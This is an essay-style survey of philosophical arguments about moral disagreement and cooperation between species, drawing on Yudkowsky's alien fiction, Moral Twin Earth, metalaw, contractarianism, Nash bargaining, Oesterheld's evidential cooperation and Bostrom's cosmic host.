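| Babyeaters | The sacrifice of children they love for the good of the tribe | Eating their young only before they become conscious | The sacrifice that gives the practice its meaning |
| Superhappies | Pleasure, shared feeling and the end of suffering | A taste for art, humour and more complicated pleasures, and the eating of unconscious infants | A simple way of life with no customs that seem pointless to them |
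| Humans | Love, freedom, art and the welfare of children | An end to pain and embarrassment, and the eating of unconscious infants | Feelings that have shaped human character, and the choice of whether to keep them |

The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to change the whole species anyway. The Superhappies believe that they offered a fair compromise and that the Babyeaters broke off cooperation by rejecting it. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the humans accept the change. In the other, the crew blows up the star of a human colony to close the route to the rest of humanity, leaving the colonists only a few hours to escape.

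When Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, he invited readers to propose what the crew should do. Several commenters thought the terms were lopsided. One wrote that people care far more about keeping their identity than about the total satisfaction of everyone's wishes, and that alien jokes don't make up for losing it. Another suggested that humans could live without pain by default but switch it on if they chose. That would suit humans, who value deciding for themselves, but the Superhappies seem not to value individual choice. A third asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction. If a species compromises with everyone it meets, its values will come to depend on whom it has met.

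Yudkowsky's account of "good" fits the Babyeaters better than the Superhappies. The Babyeaters pursue something that hardly any human would want on reflection. The Superhappies pursue happiness and sympathy, which humans also value, but take them to a point that most of the crew finds horrible. They also differ from the mind without boredom. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, on the fan wiki All The Tropes, objects that they have friends, invent things, explore space and delight in meeting strangers, so the usual reasons for finding a life of pure pleasure ugly don't apply to them. A human who turns down their offer therefore needs to do more than say that they pursue something else. She has to explain, in terms of her own values, why a childhood with some pain is better than one without.

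### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for views of this kind in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam about a planet that looks just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Putnam argued that "water" refers to one substance on Earth and another on that planet. A visitor from Earth who learned the chemistry would stop arguing with the locals about whether their rivers contain water, because the two peoples had been using the word for different substances.

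The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act. In the thought experiment, human use of these words tracks the consequences of actions, while theirs tracks a set of strict duties, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. Horgan and Timmons think that a visitor who discovered this would conclude that the two peoples disagree about what is right, not that their words have different meanings. If she is correct, the words mean the same on both planets, and the local people's values do not settle what the words refer to.

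Horgan and Timmons argued against realists who think that a moral word refers to whatever property causes people to use it as they do. Yudkowsky appeals instead to what people would value on reflection, but he also implies that two peoples whose reflective values differ are talking about different subjects, so the objection applies to his view too. It applies even to the pebble-sorters. Their word "correct" means something like "prime", but they also believe that sorting pebbles is the only *justified* reason to eat, and they use the word "justified" to decide how to live. A human who says that hunger justifies eating seems to contradict them.

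Yudkowsky could answer that the two sides clash in their aims, not their beliefs. Charles Stevenson drew this distinction in the 1930s and 1940s. Two people who want to go to different restaurants are in conflict even if they agree on every fact about the food. The human crew and the adult Babyeaters are in conflict in the same way, because the crew wants the Babyeater children to live and the adults want to eat them.

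David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offer another explanation in "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013). Two sports fans may know everything about a champion racehorse and still argue over whether he is an athlete. They are arguing about how to use the word, which matters because being called an athlete is an honour. Humans and twins might likewise mean different things by "right" and argue over which meaning should guide conduct.

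Janice Dowell doubts the visitor's intuition itself. In "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016), she argues that we are competent judges of what words mean in languages we speak, but nobody speaks the twins' language, so our sense of what their words mean is poor evidence for any theory. This is a fair point about pebble-sorters, but it is less convincing about twins who resemble us in everything except the balance between guilt and sympathy, since we would translate their words without hesitation.

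Stevenson's distinction explains why humans and Babyeaters would fight, but not the feeling that one side is *mistaken*. Yudkowsky has to grant that a Babyeater speaks truly when it calls the eating of children "good" in its own language. He can add that this statement, like a true remark about primes, is not about goodness. Someone who cannot accept this has a reason to be a stronger kind of realist. Horgan and Timmons instead concluded that moral judgments do not describe a property at all.

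### Whose volition should count

If "good" refers to human values after reflection, then anyone who wants a powerful machine to do good must decide whose values it should extrapolate. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal imagined a small team of programmers with the power to settle the future. They would be wise not to make their present opinions permanent, since ancient Greeks who did so would have preserved opinions they would have rejected had they understood more. This gives the programmers a reason to extrapolate their own wishes, but not to consult anyone else's.

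The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), lists Yudkowsky's reasons for including the rest of humankind, such as fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would wish others to act in your place. Yudkowsky also argues that the programmers should not behave as if someone had appointed them to determine humanity's destiny, and that including everyone gives other people less cause to fight over the machine.

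In "Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning" (2023), Adrià Moret proposes that a superintelligent machine should take direct account of all sentient beings, because it would affect animals and any sentient digital minds as well as people. He thinks doing so would greatly reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. If the machine followed only human wishes, animals would be safe only if humans, on reflection, cared enough about them.

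A defender of the narrower group can reply that the machine will give animals a say if humans would want that on reflection. Starting with humans keeps that option open, while including animals from the start might be impossible to undo if it turned out to be a mistake. But the programmers could have used the same argument to start with only themselves, promising the rest of humanity a say if they would want that on reflection. Yudkowsky did not think that promise was good enough for humans, and it is hard to see why other beings should have to accept it.

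An animal's extrapolated volition is also harder to specify. A hen wants food and a place to scratch, but has no opinion about what it ought to want. Giving it enough intelligence to form one might replace the hen with another mind. Moret's proposal is easier to apply to a hen's interests than to its considered wishes.

In the Babyeaters' case, the result depends heavily on the method. Every year they kill about ten times as many children as there are adults, so the victims would be a large majority if all sentient beings were counted. But if we counted what each child would want as a well-informed adult, the child might be recorded as approving of the killing, because the few who survive do approve.

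Carlsmith takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Moret's. He thinks that if people already share the world with artificial minds by the time the programmers choose, and those minds are moral patients, at least as intelligent as humans, and have very different values, they should plausibly have a say too. It would be speciesist to exclude them for not being human. If the programmers excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same reasoning would justify excluding many humans, and eventually everyone but the programmers.

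### Respect for agents whose aims we reject

A simple way to respect other agents is to give every preference weight, whoever has it and whatever it is for. *Preference utilitarianism* says that morality consists entirely of satisfying preferences as far as possible. Carlsmith sees why this appeals to people who don't want to impose their own arbitrary will on the world, but he thinks it fails because it counts a sadist's wish to torture as a reason for the torture, so enough sadists could outweigh a victim. It would also require humans to help turn the universe into paperclips if enough beings wanted them.

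Carlsmith still gives alien preferences some moral weight. If aliens do not want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks we should also help them in their own projects when this requires little sacrifice from us, treat them with dignity and refuse to enslave them. None of this requires us to adopt their goals, especially if those goals are evil and not merely pointless.

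He illustrates this with an imaginary group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Liberal societies have long tolerated neighbours with strange hobbies. A utilitarian has more trouble tolerating them, because their resources would produce more happiness if used differently. Carlsmith points out that utilitarianism could in theory require killing everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure.

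Respect for boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home or country, protects the paperclip-lovers. Carlsmith thinks that a human who woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip-makers, with no suffering and little happiness, should probably leave them mostly alone. The human could move to another planet, but should not seize the factories to make something better. But boundaries do not protect people who torture their children at home, and this exception would allow humans to rescue the young Babyeaters.

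Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip-lovers honestly outcompete everyone else. They never break a law or hurt anyone, and other people keep large and secure homes, but nearly all the resources of the future go into paperclips. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it differs in kind from an invasion, and that it would not justify the violence people may use against someone trying to kill them. Respect for boundaries is therefore not enough for a good future. Love and joy will last only if agents who care about them keep enough power to protect them.

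Carlsmith doesn't expect every rational mind to accept this ethic, and he admits that drawing its lines requires specifically human values. The Superhappies could use his exception against us. They think that human parents allow terrible suffering inside their own borders, and they propose to stop it. A human might answer that most people who grew up with some pain are glad to have lived as they did, but the Babyeaters who survived their childhood would say the same.

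## Rules and bargains between species that meet

Humans and Superhappies disagree about whether children should ever feel pain, but they could still agree not to fire on each other's ships. Two species may keep the same rule for different reasons, just as countries with different religions can keep a border treaty. On this view, a common system requires agreement on rules but not shared values. The difficulty is finding terms that both sides have reason to accept, especially if one side is much stronger.

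### Haley's rule

Andrew G. Haley, an American lawyer, proposed such a system in 1956 at an astronautical congress in Rome. He called it *metalaw*, a law for intelligent beings of different natures. Freitas (1979) explains in *Xenology* why Haley rejected the ordinary golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. Two species are bound to differ in their bodies, minds and societies, so by following the rule each would impose its own wants on the other, possibly with fatal results. For example, a host who provided warm, oxygen-rich air might kill a guest from a cold methane world. The Superhappies follow the ordinary rule when they offer to abolish human pain, because they would want the same in our place.

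Haley's alternative, Time magazine reported, was to "do unto others as they would have done unto them". To follow this rule, a species has to find out what the other wants, and Freitas points out that the contact needed to do so could itself cause damage. Haley later wrote that no ship should land on an inhabited planet until the inhabitants had invited its crew and the crew knew that contact would injure neither side.

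A more serious problem is that the other species may want something terrible. S. W. Greenwood, an early critic, asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wants his vehicle, equipment and crew. Taken literally, Haley's rule requires him to hand them over.

Bohlander's *Metalaw* adapts a harder case from Patricia Sterns. Humans have fought a war alongside an alien species that by custom enslaves and eats its defeated enemies, and the aliens will take great offence if the humans don't join in. Under Haley's rule, each species should treat the other as the other wishes, so the humans should join in and the aliens should excuse them. Bohlander concludes that the two duties cancel out when wishes conflict, and that the rule doesn't help in finding a compromise.

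The defeated enemies presumably want to live. If the rule covers their wishes too, humans cannot satisfy everyone, and the rule does not settle whose wishes come first. The same problem arises with the Babyeaters, since the adults want to eat the children and the children want to survive. Haley's rule needs a second principle for deciding which wishes others have a duty to satisfy.

### Fasan's order of priority

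The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan offered a fuller code in *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970). It has eleven rules, which run roughly as follows:

1. No party may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if obeying would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have, in principle, equal rights and value.
4. Each has a right to self-determination.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
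6. Each is entitled to living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harm.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
9. A species that causes damage must repair it.
10. Species must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

Fasan put the rule about impossibility first because no living thing can do the impossible, and the rule about suicide second because he considered self-preservation the most basic instinct of life. Freitas presents the whole list in descending order of importance. But in the wording Bohlander quotes, Fasan describes the rules that follow from the fifth as equally valid.

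Fasan's code handles the victory feast better than Haley's rule does, because eating the defeated enemies would break the code's fifth rule whatever the allies want. Its second rule also releases a species from any duty that would destroy it, whereas Haley had written in 1958 that it would be better to destroy mankind than to violate metalaw.

Fasan derived his rules from Kant's categorical imperative and the biological claim that living things survive by resisting entropy, or disorder. He therefore argued that harming an intelligent species is wrong because it increases disorder for that species. He also argued that a species with a will to live will not consider itself inferior, and that none may consider itself superior, since every other species could then do the same.

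Neither argument would persuade a Throg. A creature that resists its own decay has no evident reason to prevent anyone else's, and critics found the same gap in Korsgaard's argument. A Throg could also accept the principle that the strongest species rules, if it expected to remain the strongest. Fasan avoids part of the problem by assuming that every partner in metalaw has free will and empathy. This excludes species without empathy, though humans would probably need protection from those species most.

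Bohlander finds some of the rules unclear and partly contradictory. The first rule may cover ethical as well as physical impossibility, so humans could refuse to eat prisoners because their morality forbids it, but the aliens could say that their own forbids sparing prisoners. He also warns that a species could combine its right of self-defence with the priority of its own preservation to justify exterminating another. Metalaw provides no court to judge such a claim. As a test, Bohlander imagines a colony ship that reaches Earth's orbit carrying most of a nomadic species. He asks whether human laws of war would still forbid destroying the ship if humanity otherwise faced slavery or extinction.

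### Gauthier and Hume on unequal parties

Contractarians try to base rules on each side's own interests, without assuming empathy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that rational agents would accept moral limits even if they took no interest in one another. When everyone pursues only their own advantage, they often all end up worse off than they could have been. For example, two species that both arm against attack may each prefer that neither did. Gauthier thinks it is rational to become the kind of agent who keeps beneficial agreements with others who are likely to keep them too. This requires the parties to judge one another's intentions fairly well, which would be harder with extraterrestrials than with people.

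The theory protects only those who have something to offer. Gauthier accepts that animals, for instance, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. David Hume had described a similar limit in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans and so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound to treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing without our permission.

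This follows from Hume's account of justice as rules, chiefly about property, that people keep because the rules are useful to society. Rules that restrain the strong benefit them only if the weak can cause trouble or withhold help. Hume knew how easily people abuse this idea. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and to abandon both justice and humanity.

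Humans might be the weaker species. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that people have had radio for only about a century, so any other civilization is probably much older. One that could reach us would also have solved problems in interstellar travel or communication that we have not. They think humans would almost certainly lose a fight. The former diplomat Michael Michaud, whom Bohlander quotes, objects that nobody has shown this and that assuming it would be "preemptive capitulation". Still, a species that cannot resist would be foolish to rely on a theory that gives it no claim to justice.

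The gentleness Hume describes may not help us either, because it comes from human feeling. He opens the *Enquiry* by asking whether morals bind every rational being or depend on the human constitution, and he gives feeling a large part in the answer. Visitors with a different constitution might feel no pity for us. If they did pity us, they might care for us without granting us dignity, which is how Peters proposes treating less intelligent extraterrestrials. Peters also expects that humans would exploit such beings if they thought of them in economic terms.

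The philosopher Brian Barry objects in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most when power is very unequal. Another kind of contract theory can accommodate this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism contrasts Gauthier with John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, who start from people's commitment to standards they can justify to each person. On their approach, someone's weakness is no reason to ignore their objection. But this approach loses Gauthier's main advantage, because it gives visitors who do not care about justifying themselves to us no reason to follow such standards.

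### Dividing twenty worlds

Suppose two species, A and B, find ten cold worlds and ten warm ones. A gets 3 units of value from each cold world and 1 from each warm world, and B gets the reverse. If each takes five worlds of each kind, each gets (5 × 3) + (5 × 1) = 20. If A takes all the cold worlds and B all the warm ones, each gets 10 × 3 = 30. Both gain from this split even if they disagree about what worlds are for, as they might if one wanted to build cities and the other to grow forests.

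The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such deals in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). Each side has a *fallback*, the amount it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the sides' gains over their fallbacks. He derived it from a few conditions, including that the deal should waste nothing and treat the sides alike if their situations are alike.

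We can find the solution by starting with 30 each. Giving A one warm world as well would add 1 to A's total and take 3 from B's. So when A's total, *a*, is at least 30, B can have at most 120 − 3*a*.

If both fallbacks are 0, the product is *a*(120 − 3*a*). At *a* = 30 it is 30 × 30 = 900. If A gets one more warm world, the product drops to 31 × 27 = 837, and it keeps falling as A gets more. It also falls if B takes cold worlds, so the solution is 30 each.

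Now suppose that A could secure 25 alone, while B's fallback is still 0. The product becomes (*a* − 25)(120 − 3*a*). This is zero when *a* is 25 or 40, and its highest point is halfway between, at 32.5. B then gets 120 − 97.5 = 22.5. The product is 7.5 × 22.5 = 168.75, compared with 5 × 30 = 150 for the equal deal. A takes the ten cold worlds and two and a half of the warm ones, so the two species have to share a planet. Higher fallbacks for A change the result further:

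| What A could secure alone | A's total | B's total | Warm worlds that go to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 35 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, A can take every world without B's help, so they have nothing to bargain over. B is in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

Nash requires that the choice of worlds not depend on the units each side uses to measure value, which makes his solution attractive for species with nothing in common. If B multiplied all its numbers by ten, each side would still get the same worlds, so nobody has to work out whether a forest means as much to B as a city means to A. For the same reason, the solution cannot show that B needs the worlds more than A does.

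### Mutual benefit and fairness

Both species have a reason to sign the deal in the third row, since A gets 37.5 instead of 35 and B gets 7.5 instead of nothing, but the terms may still be unfair. Their fairness seems to depend partly on why A could secure 35 alone. A might have built ships that reach planets B could never use. Or A might be able to drive B's settlers off planets where they already live, in which case B is making concessions so that A won't attack.

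Gauthier distinguishes these cases by excluding from the bargain anything a party gained by making others worse off than they would have been in its absence. If A could get its 25 only by force, its fallback returns to 0 and each party again gets 30. If A came by its advantage honestly, Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains favours A even more than Nash's does. Under his rule, each party receives the same proportion of the largest gain it could have claimed, so A gets about 33.8 and B about 18.6.

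But A needs a reason to accept the limit on force. Gauthier argues that others will refuse to cooperate with a predator. That may persuade A if it could secure 25 alone, because it would lose the benefits of a deal, but if A can take all twenty worlds, it loses nothing when B refuses to cooperate.

Rawls's approach makes fairness easier to judge. If the negotiators did not know which species they belonged to, most would prefer 30 each to a deal in which they might end up with 7.5. This is a good argument that the unequal deal is unfair, but a species that knows it is the stronger one could agree and still refuse the equal deal.

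### When there is no good bargain

A and B can easily agree in this example because they want different worlds. If both got 3 from every cold world and 1 from every warm one, any gain for one would be a loss for the other. They would then have reason to agree only if a deal spared them the damage of fighting.

Species can also have opposed values, so that each wants less of what the other values. Even then, they may be able to trade if they care most about different things. Toby Ord, in "Moral Trade" (2015), discusses people who exchange favours for moral reasons. For instance, one person might give up meat if another gives more money to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it. Humans might similarly offer to help the Babyeaters with something they value if the Babyeaters eat their young before the young become conscious. But the Babyeaters refused that change in the story,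 and might not accept it whatever humans offered in return.

Ord notes that each party must trust the other to keep its promise, and trust that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. The second kind of trust is especially hard to establish with a newly discovered species. If humans paid one species to stop harming its children, another might start a cruel practice, or pretend it was about to, in order to collect a payment.

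Threats make this worse. Suppose that A could secure 25 alone and B could secure 20. Nash's solution is then 30 each. If A can convince B that it will destroy B's 20 unless it gets better terms, and A would lose nothing by doing so, B's fallback drops to 0 and the solution becomes 32.5 for A and 22.5 for B. A gains 2.5 and B loses 7.5, although A has produced nothing. Nash later let each side choose a threat before bargaining began, so that the threats set the fallbacks ("Two-Person Cooperative Games", 1953).

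A species that cares about others gives an enemy more to threaten. Someone could coerce humans by threatening to torture animals on a distant planet, but the same threat would have no effect on a paperclip maximizer. Humans could try to make threats useless by refusing to give in to any of them. That works only if the other side believes humans will refuse before it acts, and humans would sometimes have to bear the harm to prove they meant it. Distance would make this harder. A message to a planet 50 light years away and its reply would take a century, as Baum and colleagues note. They also cite the view that such delays would make interstellar war too hard to coordinate, so distance may weaken some threats as well as some promises.

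The strongest species may still have a selfish reason for restraint. Freitas argues that a society that attacks every alien it meets will one day attack a stronger one and be destroyed. This is a reason not to attack strangers of unknown strength, but a weaker reason to spare an obviously helpless species. A powerful species would have this reason to spare humans only if it expected to meet a stronger one that would learn how it had treated us and care. Some philosophers think even civilizations that never meet could have a related reason to cooperate.

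Bargains can also harm those who take no part in them. If the warm worlds already have animals, A and B could reach a deal that satisfies both and leaves the animals with nowhere to live. A principle that doesn't depend on bargaining power could protect the animals.

### Baum's universalist ethics

*Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum, 2010) considers *universalist* species, which give equal weight to whatever they value, no matter which civilization has it. If such a species values happiness, it counts human happiness as much as its own. It might choose not to destroy us, even if it could, because we are happy.

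A universalist who wanted the largest total in the example would give the cold worlds to A and the warm ones to B, for a total of 60. A's military strength would not affect this choice. In the deal where A could secure 25 alone, the total is only 55.

Universalism protects the weak only if they are good at producing what matters. Suppose A gets 4 from each warm world instead of 1. The largest possible total is then 70, and A gets all of it. Nash's solution from fallbacks of 0 would give A 35 and B 26.25, so B would do much better in a bargain between equals than under universalism. Unlike Nash's method, universalism also requires a common scale of value for the two species.

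Baum accepts that this reasoning could require a species to sacrifice itself. In *The Ethics of Outer Space* (2016), he argues that every species' experiences deserve equal weight and imagines humans meeting beings capable of much better experiences. Humans might then have reason to destroy themselves to make room for these beings. Baum grants that this may sound absurd but calls it sacrifice for the greater good. Fasan's second rule would release humans from such a duty.

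Equal weight does not guarantee kindness, because the outcome also depends on what a species values. A universalist species that values healthy ecosystems might remove humans to restore Earth's, and one that values lifeless landscapes might destroy all life here. A selfish species might ignore us, or enjoy watching us as people enjoy watching zoo animals. Baum doubts that we could count on trading with much more advanced beings, any more than chickens can count on trading with us.

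He also describes a case in which both sides want to give way. Humans value good experiences, which they find the extraterrestrials are better at having, while the extraterrestrials value flourishing ecosystems, which they find humans are better at maintaining. Each species would serve its own values by leaving everything to the other, so they might race to destroy themselves first. A treaty in which both survived and shared the available worlds would guarantee each species some of what it wanted, so even two species with no selfish aims could have reason to bargain.

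## Shared norms among civilizations that never meet

In a very large universe, most civilizations would be too far apart to exchange messages, so they could not make each other offers or punish broken promises. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that they may still have reason to help one another. The argument starts from *superrationality*, a term that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in 1983.

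### Two copies in separate rooms

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of you and puts the two of you in identical rooms, with no way to communicate. Each of you can either send the other $10 or take $3 for yourself, and you both care only about your own money. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever your copy does, you end up $3 richer if you take the $3 than if you send the $10, so according to standard game theory, you should take it. But if you both take the $3, you get $3 each when you could have had $10 each.

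But your copy has the same brain and faces the same choice, so she will decide as you do. You will each get $10 if you send the money and $3 if you don't, so you should send it, even though this does not cause your copy to send hers. Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

The argument can hold even if the players differ somewhat. If sending the money raises the probability that the other player sends hers by *d*, you gain $10*d* on average and give up $3, so you should send it if *d* is more than 0.3. In larger groups, less similarity is enough. In one of Hofstadter's games, each of 20 players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. If giving raises the probability that each other player gives by *d*, it brings you 19 × $2 × *d* = $38*d* on average, which is better than taking the $5 if *d* is more than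 about 0.13.

This reasoning conflicts with *causal decision theory*, under which agents should consider only what their acts would cause. Under *evidential decision theory*, they should also consider what their acts would be evidence of. Oesterheld finds the case against the causal theory stronger, but most philosophers who take a side disagree with him. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30 per cent gave the causal answer to a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, and about 20 per cent gave the evidential answer.

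Critics say that evidential reasoning leads to foolish decisions in other cases. In one example, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, but the gum itself protects the throat. Chewing is evidence that you have the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to imply that you should avoid gum even though it would help you. Oesterheld answers that this correlation comes from a gene that influences decisions, whereas the copies' choices match because they reason in the same way. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy.

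### From copies to distant civilizations

Superrationality works best when the players know little about one another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells a player in the group game that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. Her own choice is then no longer useful evidence about theirs, so her reason to cooperate seems to disappear. Oesterheld expects the argument to matter little on Earth because people usually have plenty of other evidence about what their neighbours will do, but civilizations that can never observe one another have no such evidence.

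Suppose one civilization cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it at home. It can remove a little more, which is worth 1 unit by its own values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Far away, a civilization devoted to art has almost everything it wants, but many of its inhabitants are miserable, and it could help them using few resources. If the two reason alike, each can treat its own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too.

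Neither civilization has to check what the other did, and they need not limit their help to those who can return it. Oesterheld thinks we should benefit superrational agents who can do nothing for us, because our choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help us but whom we cannot help. This arrangement is more generous to the weak than Gauthier's contract, which excludes anyone with nothing to offer. But it covers only agents who reason superrationally themselves, so animals and infants benefit only if some of those agents care about them.

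The agents must also care about places they will never see. A Throg who wants only its own amusement gains nothing from events in another galaxy, so it has no reason to take part.

Oesterheld argues that an agent called Dennis cannot simply decide that the rational policy is for everyone to help Dennis, since he likes this policy only because he is Dennis. If Dana reasons in the same way, she will conclude that everyone should help Dana.

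### How strong the correlation must be

Oesterheld thinks a weak correlation is enough because a large universe contains so many agents. Suppose that 99.99 per cent ignore the argument, but a billion reason somewhat as we do. If our decision to help raises the probability that each of these will help by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more helpers.

Whether helping is worthwhile also depends on the civilizations that share our values, because they may follow our example and stop promoting those values. Suppose a million civilizations share our values and a million have different ones. Each can produce 1 unit for its own values or 20 for the other group's. If our choice to help raises everyone's probability of helping by one percentage point, we can expect 10,000 more civilizations in the other group to help us, which brings us 200,000 units. We lose 10,000 units from our allies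 and 1 from ourselves, so helping is clearly worthwhile.

But we may reason much more like civilizations that share our values. If our choice to help makes our allies 50 percentage points more likely to help and the other group only one point more likely, we still gain 200,000 units but lose 500,001. Helping would then produce a net gain only if each act of help were worth more than about 50 units. The argument therefore depends less on the number of civilizations than on how similarly minds with different values reason.

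Oesterheld expects agents to be similar enough for their decisions to correlate, because agents with almost any values can use the same decision theory. They can, but two species could share a decision theory and still disagree about whether to take this unusual argument seriously. He acknowledges that there is no agreed formal account of how these correlations work. He is less worried that our cooperation might make others defect, because the members of a large group cannot all do the opposite of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

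### A goal for all of them

Once civilizations decide to cooperate, they need to know what to promote. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same *compromise utility function*. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. The compromise is a weighted sum:

*u*\* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ represents what the first agent values and *λ*₁ is the weight it receives, and so on for all *n* agents. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. It shows that if the compromise is a utility function, and ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every agent does, then it must be equivalent to a weighted sum.

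The theorem does not specify how much weight each civilization's values should get. Oesterheld argues against giving extra weight to one's own. If two civilizations can each produce either 10 units of value for themselves or 11 for the other, they may get only 10 each if both favor their own values, but they get 11 each if both are impartial.

Impartial weights are hard to define because utility has no natural scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count for 100 times as much in the sum. Rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 can also be unfair, because a civilization that cares most about an almost unattainable state would usually lose to one that only divides outcomes into good and bad.

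Oesterheld prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain from cooperating, although he has not settled how to measure that gain. His method requires comparing gains across civilizations, but Nash's bargaining solution does not. An error in the comparison would divide the gains unevenly, but he thinks everyone would still gain something.

Once the weights are fixed, each civilization can often work alone, because the happiness it creates adds to the total regardless of what others do. Some values are not additive in this way. If an agent wants at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere in the universe, a second proof adds no value for it, and no civilization knows which of them should write the first.

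The civilizations also have to guess one another's values. Oesterheld mainly suggests studying which preferences biological evolution tends to produce and how cultures change them. For example, if natural selection usually makes social animals care about their young, we might give weight to parental love in species we will never meet. The child-eating aliens, who also love their children, show how rough such a guess could be. Oesterheld claims only that we can get weak evidence of their values.

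He advises that when we know little, we should support things that many value systems favour, such as cooperation and moral reflection, and leave harder choices to wiser descendants. If equal numbers of agents favour and oppose something, he thinks they should leave it alone. He quotes a similar suggestion from Toby Ord, that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate should redirect some of their offsetting spending to a cause they both support.

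Researchers now call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025, but says the topic is not currently a research priority for the organisation.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Oesterheld builds a common policy from the choices of separate agents. The philosopher Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers whether powerful civilizations may already have one. His draft makes the following argument:

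1. A *cosmic host* probably exists. This is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including any other universes.
2. The host may have norms.
3. If it does, we have prudential and moral reasons to respect them.
4. We should therefore design any superintelligence we build to respect them too.

Bostrom supports the first step in several ways. If our world is a computer simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. A god would also qualify as a host. Bostrom does not rely on civilizations we might observe, because he thinks it is far from certain that the observable universe contains any besides ours.

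The members of the host might share norms because their values have converged, because some of them have met, or because they predict one another's choices, as in Oesterheld's argument. Bostrom also allows that they might be in conflict, but even then they might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish someone strong enough would make them stop.

Our prudential reason is that the host may affect us or things we care about, perhaps indirectly. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, even if only the junior manager can reward or punish him.

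### Three moral grounds for deference

Bostrom offers three separate moral grounds for respecting the host's norms. One, the *constitutive* ground, is that these norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) defines a community's moral norms as the rules that would describe how its members praise and blame one another if we slightly idealized their reactions, for example by correcting simple factual errors. Communities can belong to larger ones, as families belong to a society and societies to humanity. The host's norms might be at the top, as a "higher morality".

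Because powerful people have more influence over norms, Bostrom considers whether his theory comes too close to "might makes right". He replies that communities can develop norms that protect the weak. He adds that "wrong", like "good" on Yudkowsky's account, may refer to a standard fixed by our own norms, so oppressing the powerless would be wrong even in a world whose people approved of it. This second reply makes the constitutive ground harder to defend, because if our own norms fix what "wrong" refers to, the host's norms cannot change what is wrong unless ours already defer to them.

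The *derivative* ground does not require the host's norms to be part of morality. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train and the other passengers want the window open, you have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. You would owe them this even if they knew nothing about ethics. But the passengers have to breathe the compartment's air, while a distant host may have much less at stake in what we do. The comparison works only if the host cares about our region and has some fair claim on how we behave there.

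Moral realists can defend deferring to the host on *epistemic* grounds, as a patient defers to a doctor. The host surpasses us in almost every other kind of knowledge, so it may also know moral truths better than we do. This argument assumes that greater intelligence brings moral knowledge, and that the host cares enough about morality to act on what it knows.

### Votes and superintelligence

Bostrom leaves open how much say each party would have in the norms. The host might give one vote to each person, each civilization or each joule of usable energy, or it might favour older or more powerful civilizations. A species with a trillion members on one planet would outvote a thousand individuals who controlled a star if votes went by person, but could lose to them if votes went by energy. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on the scheme that looks fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

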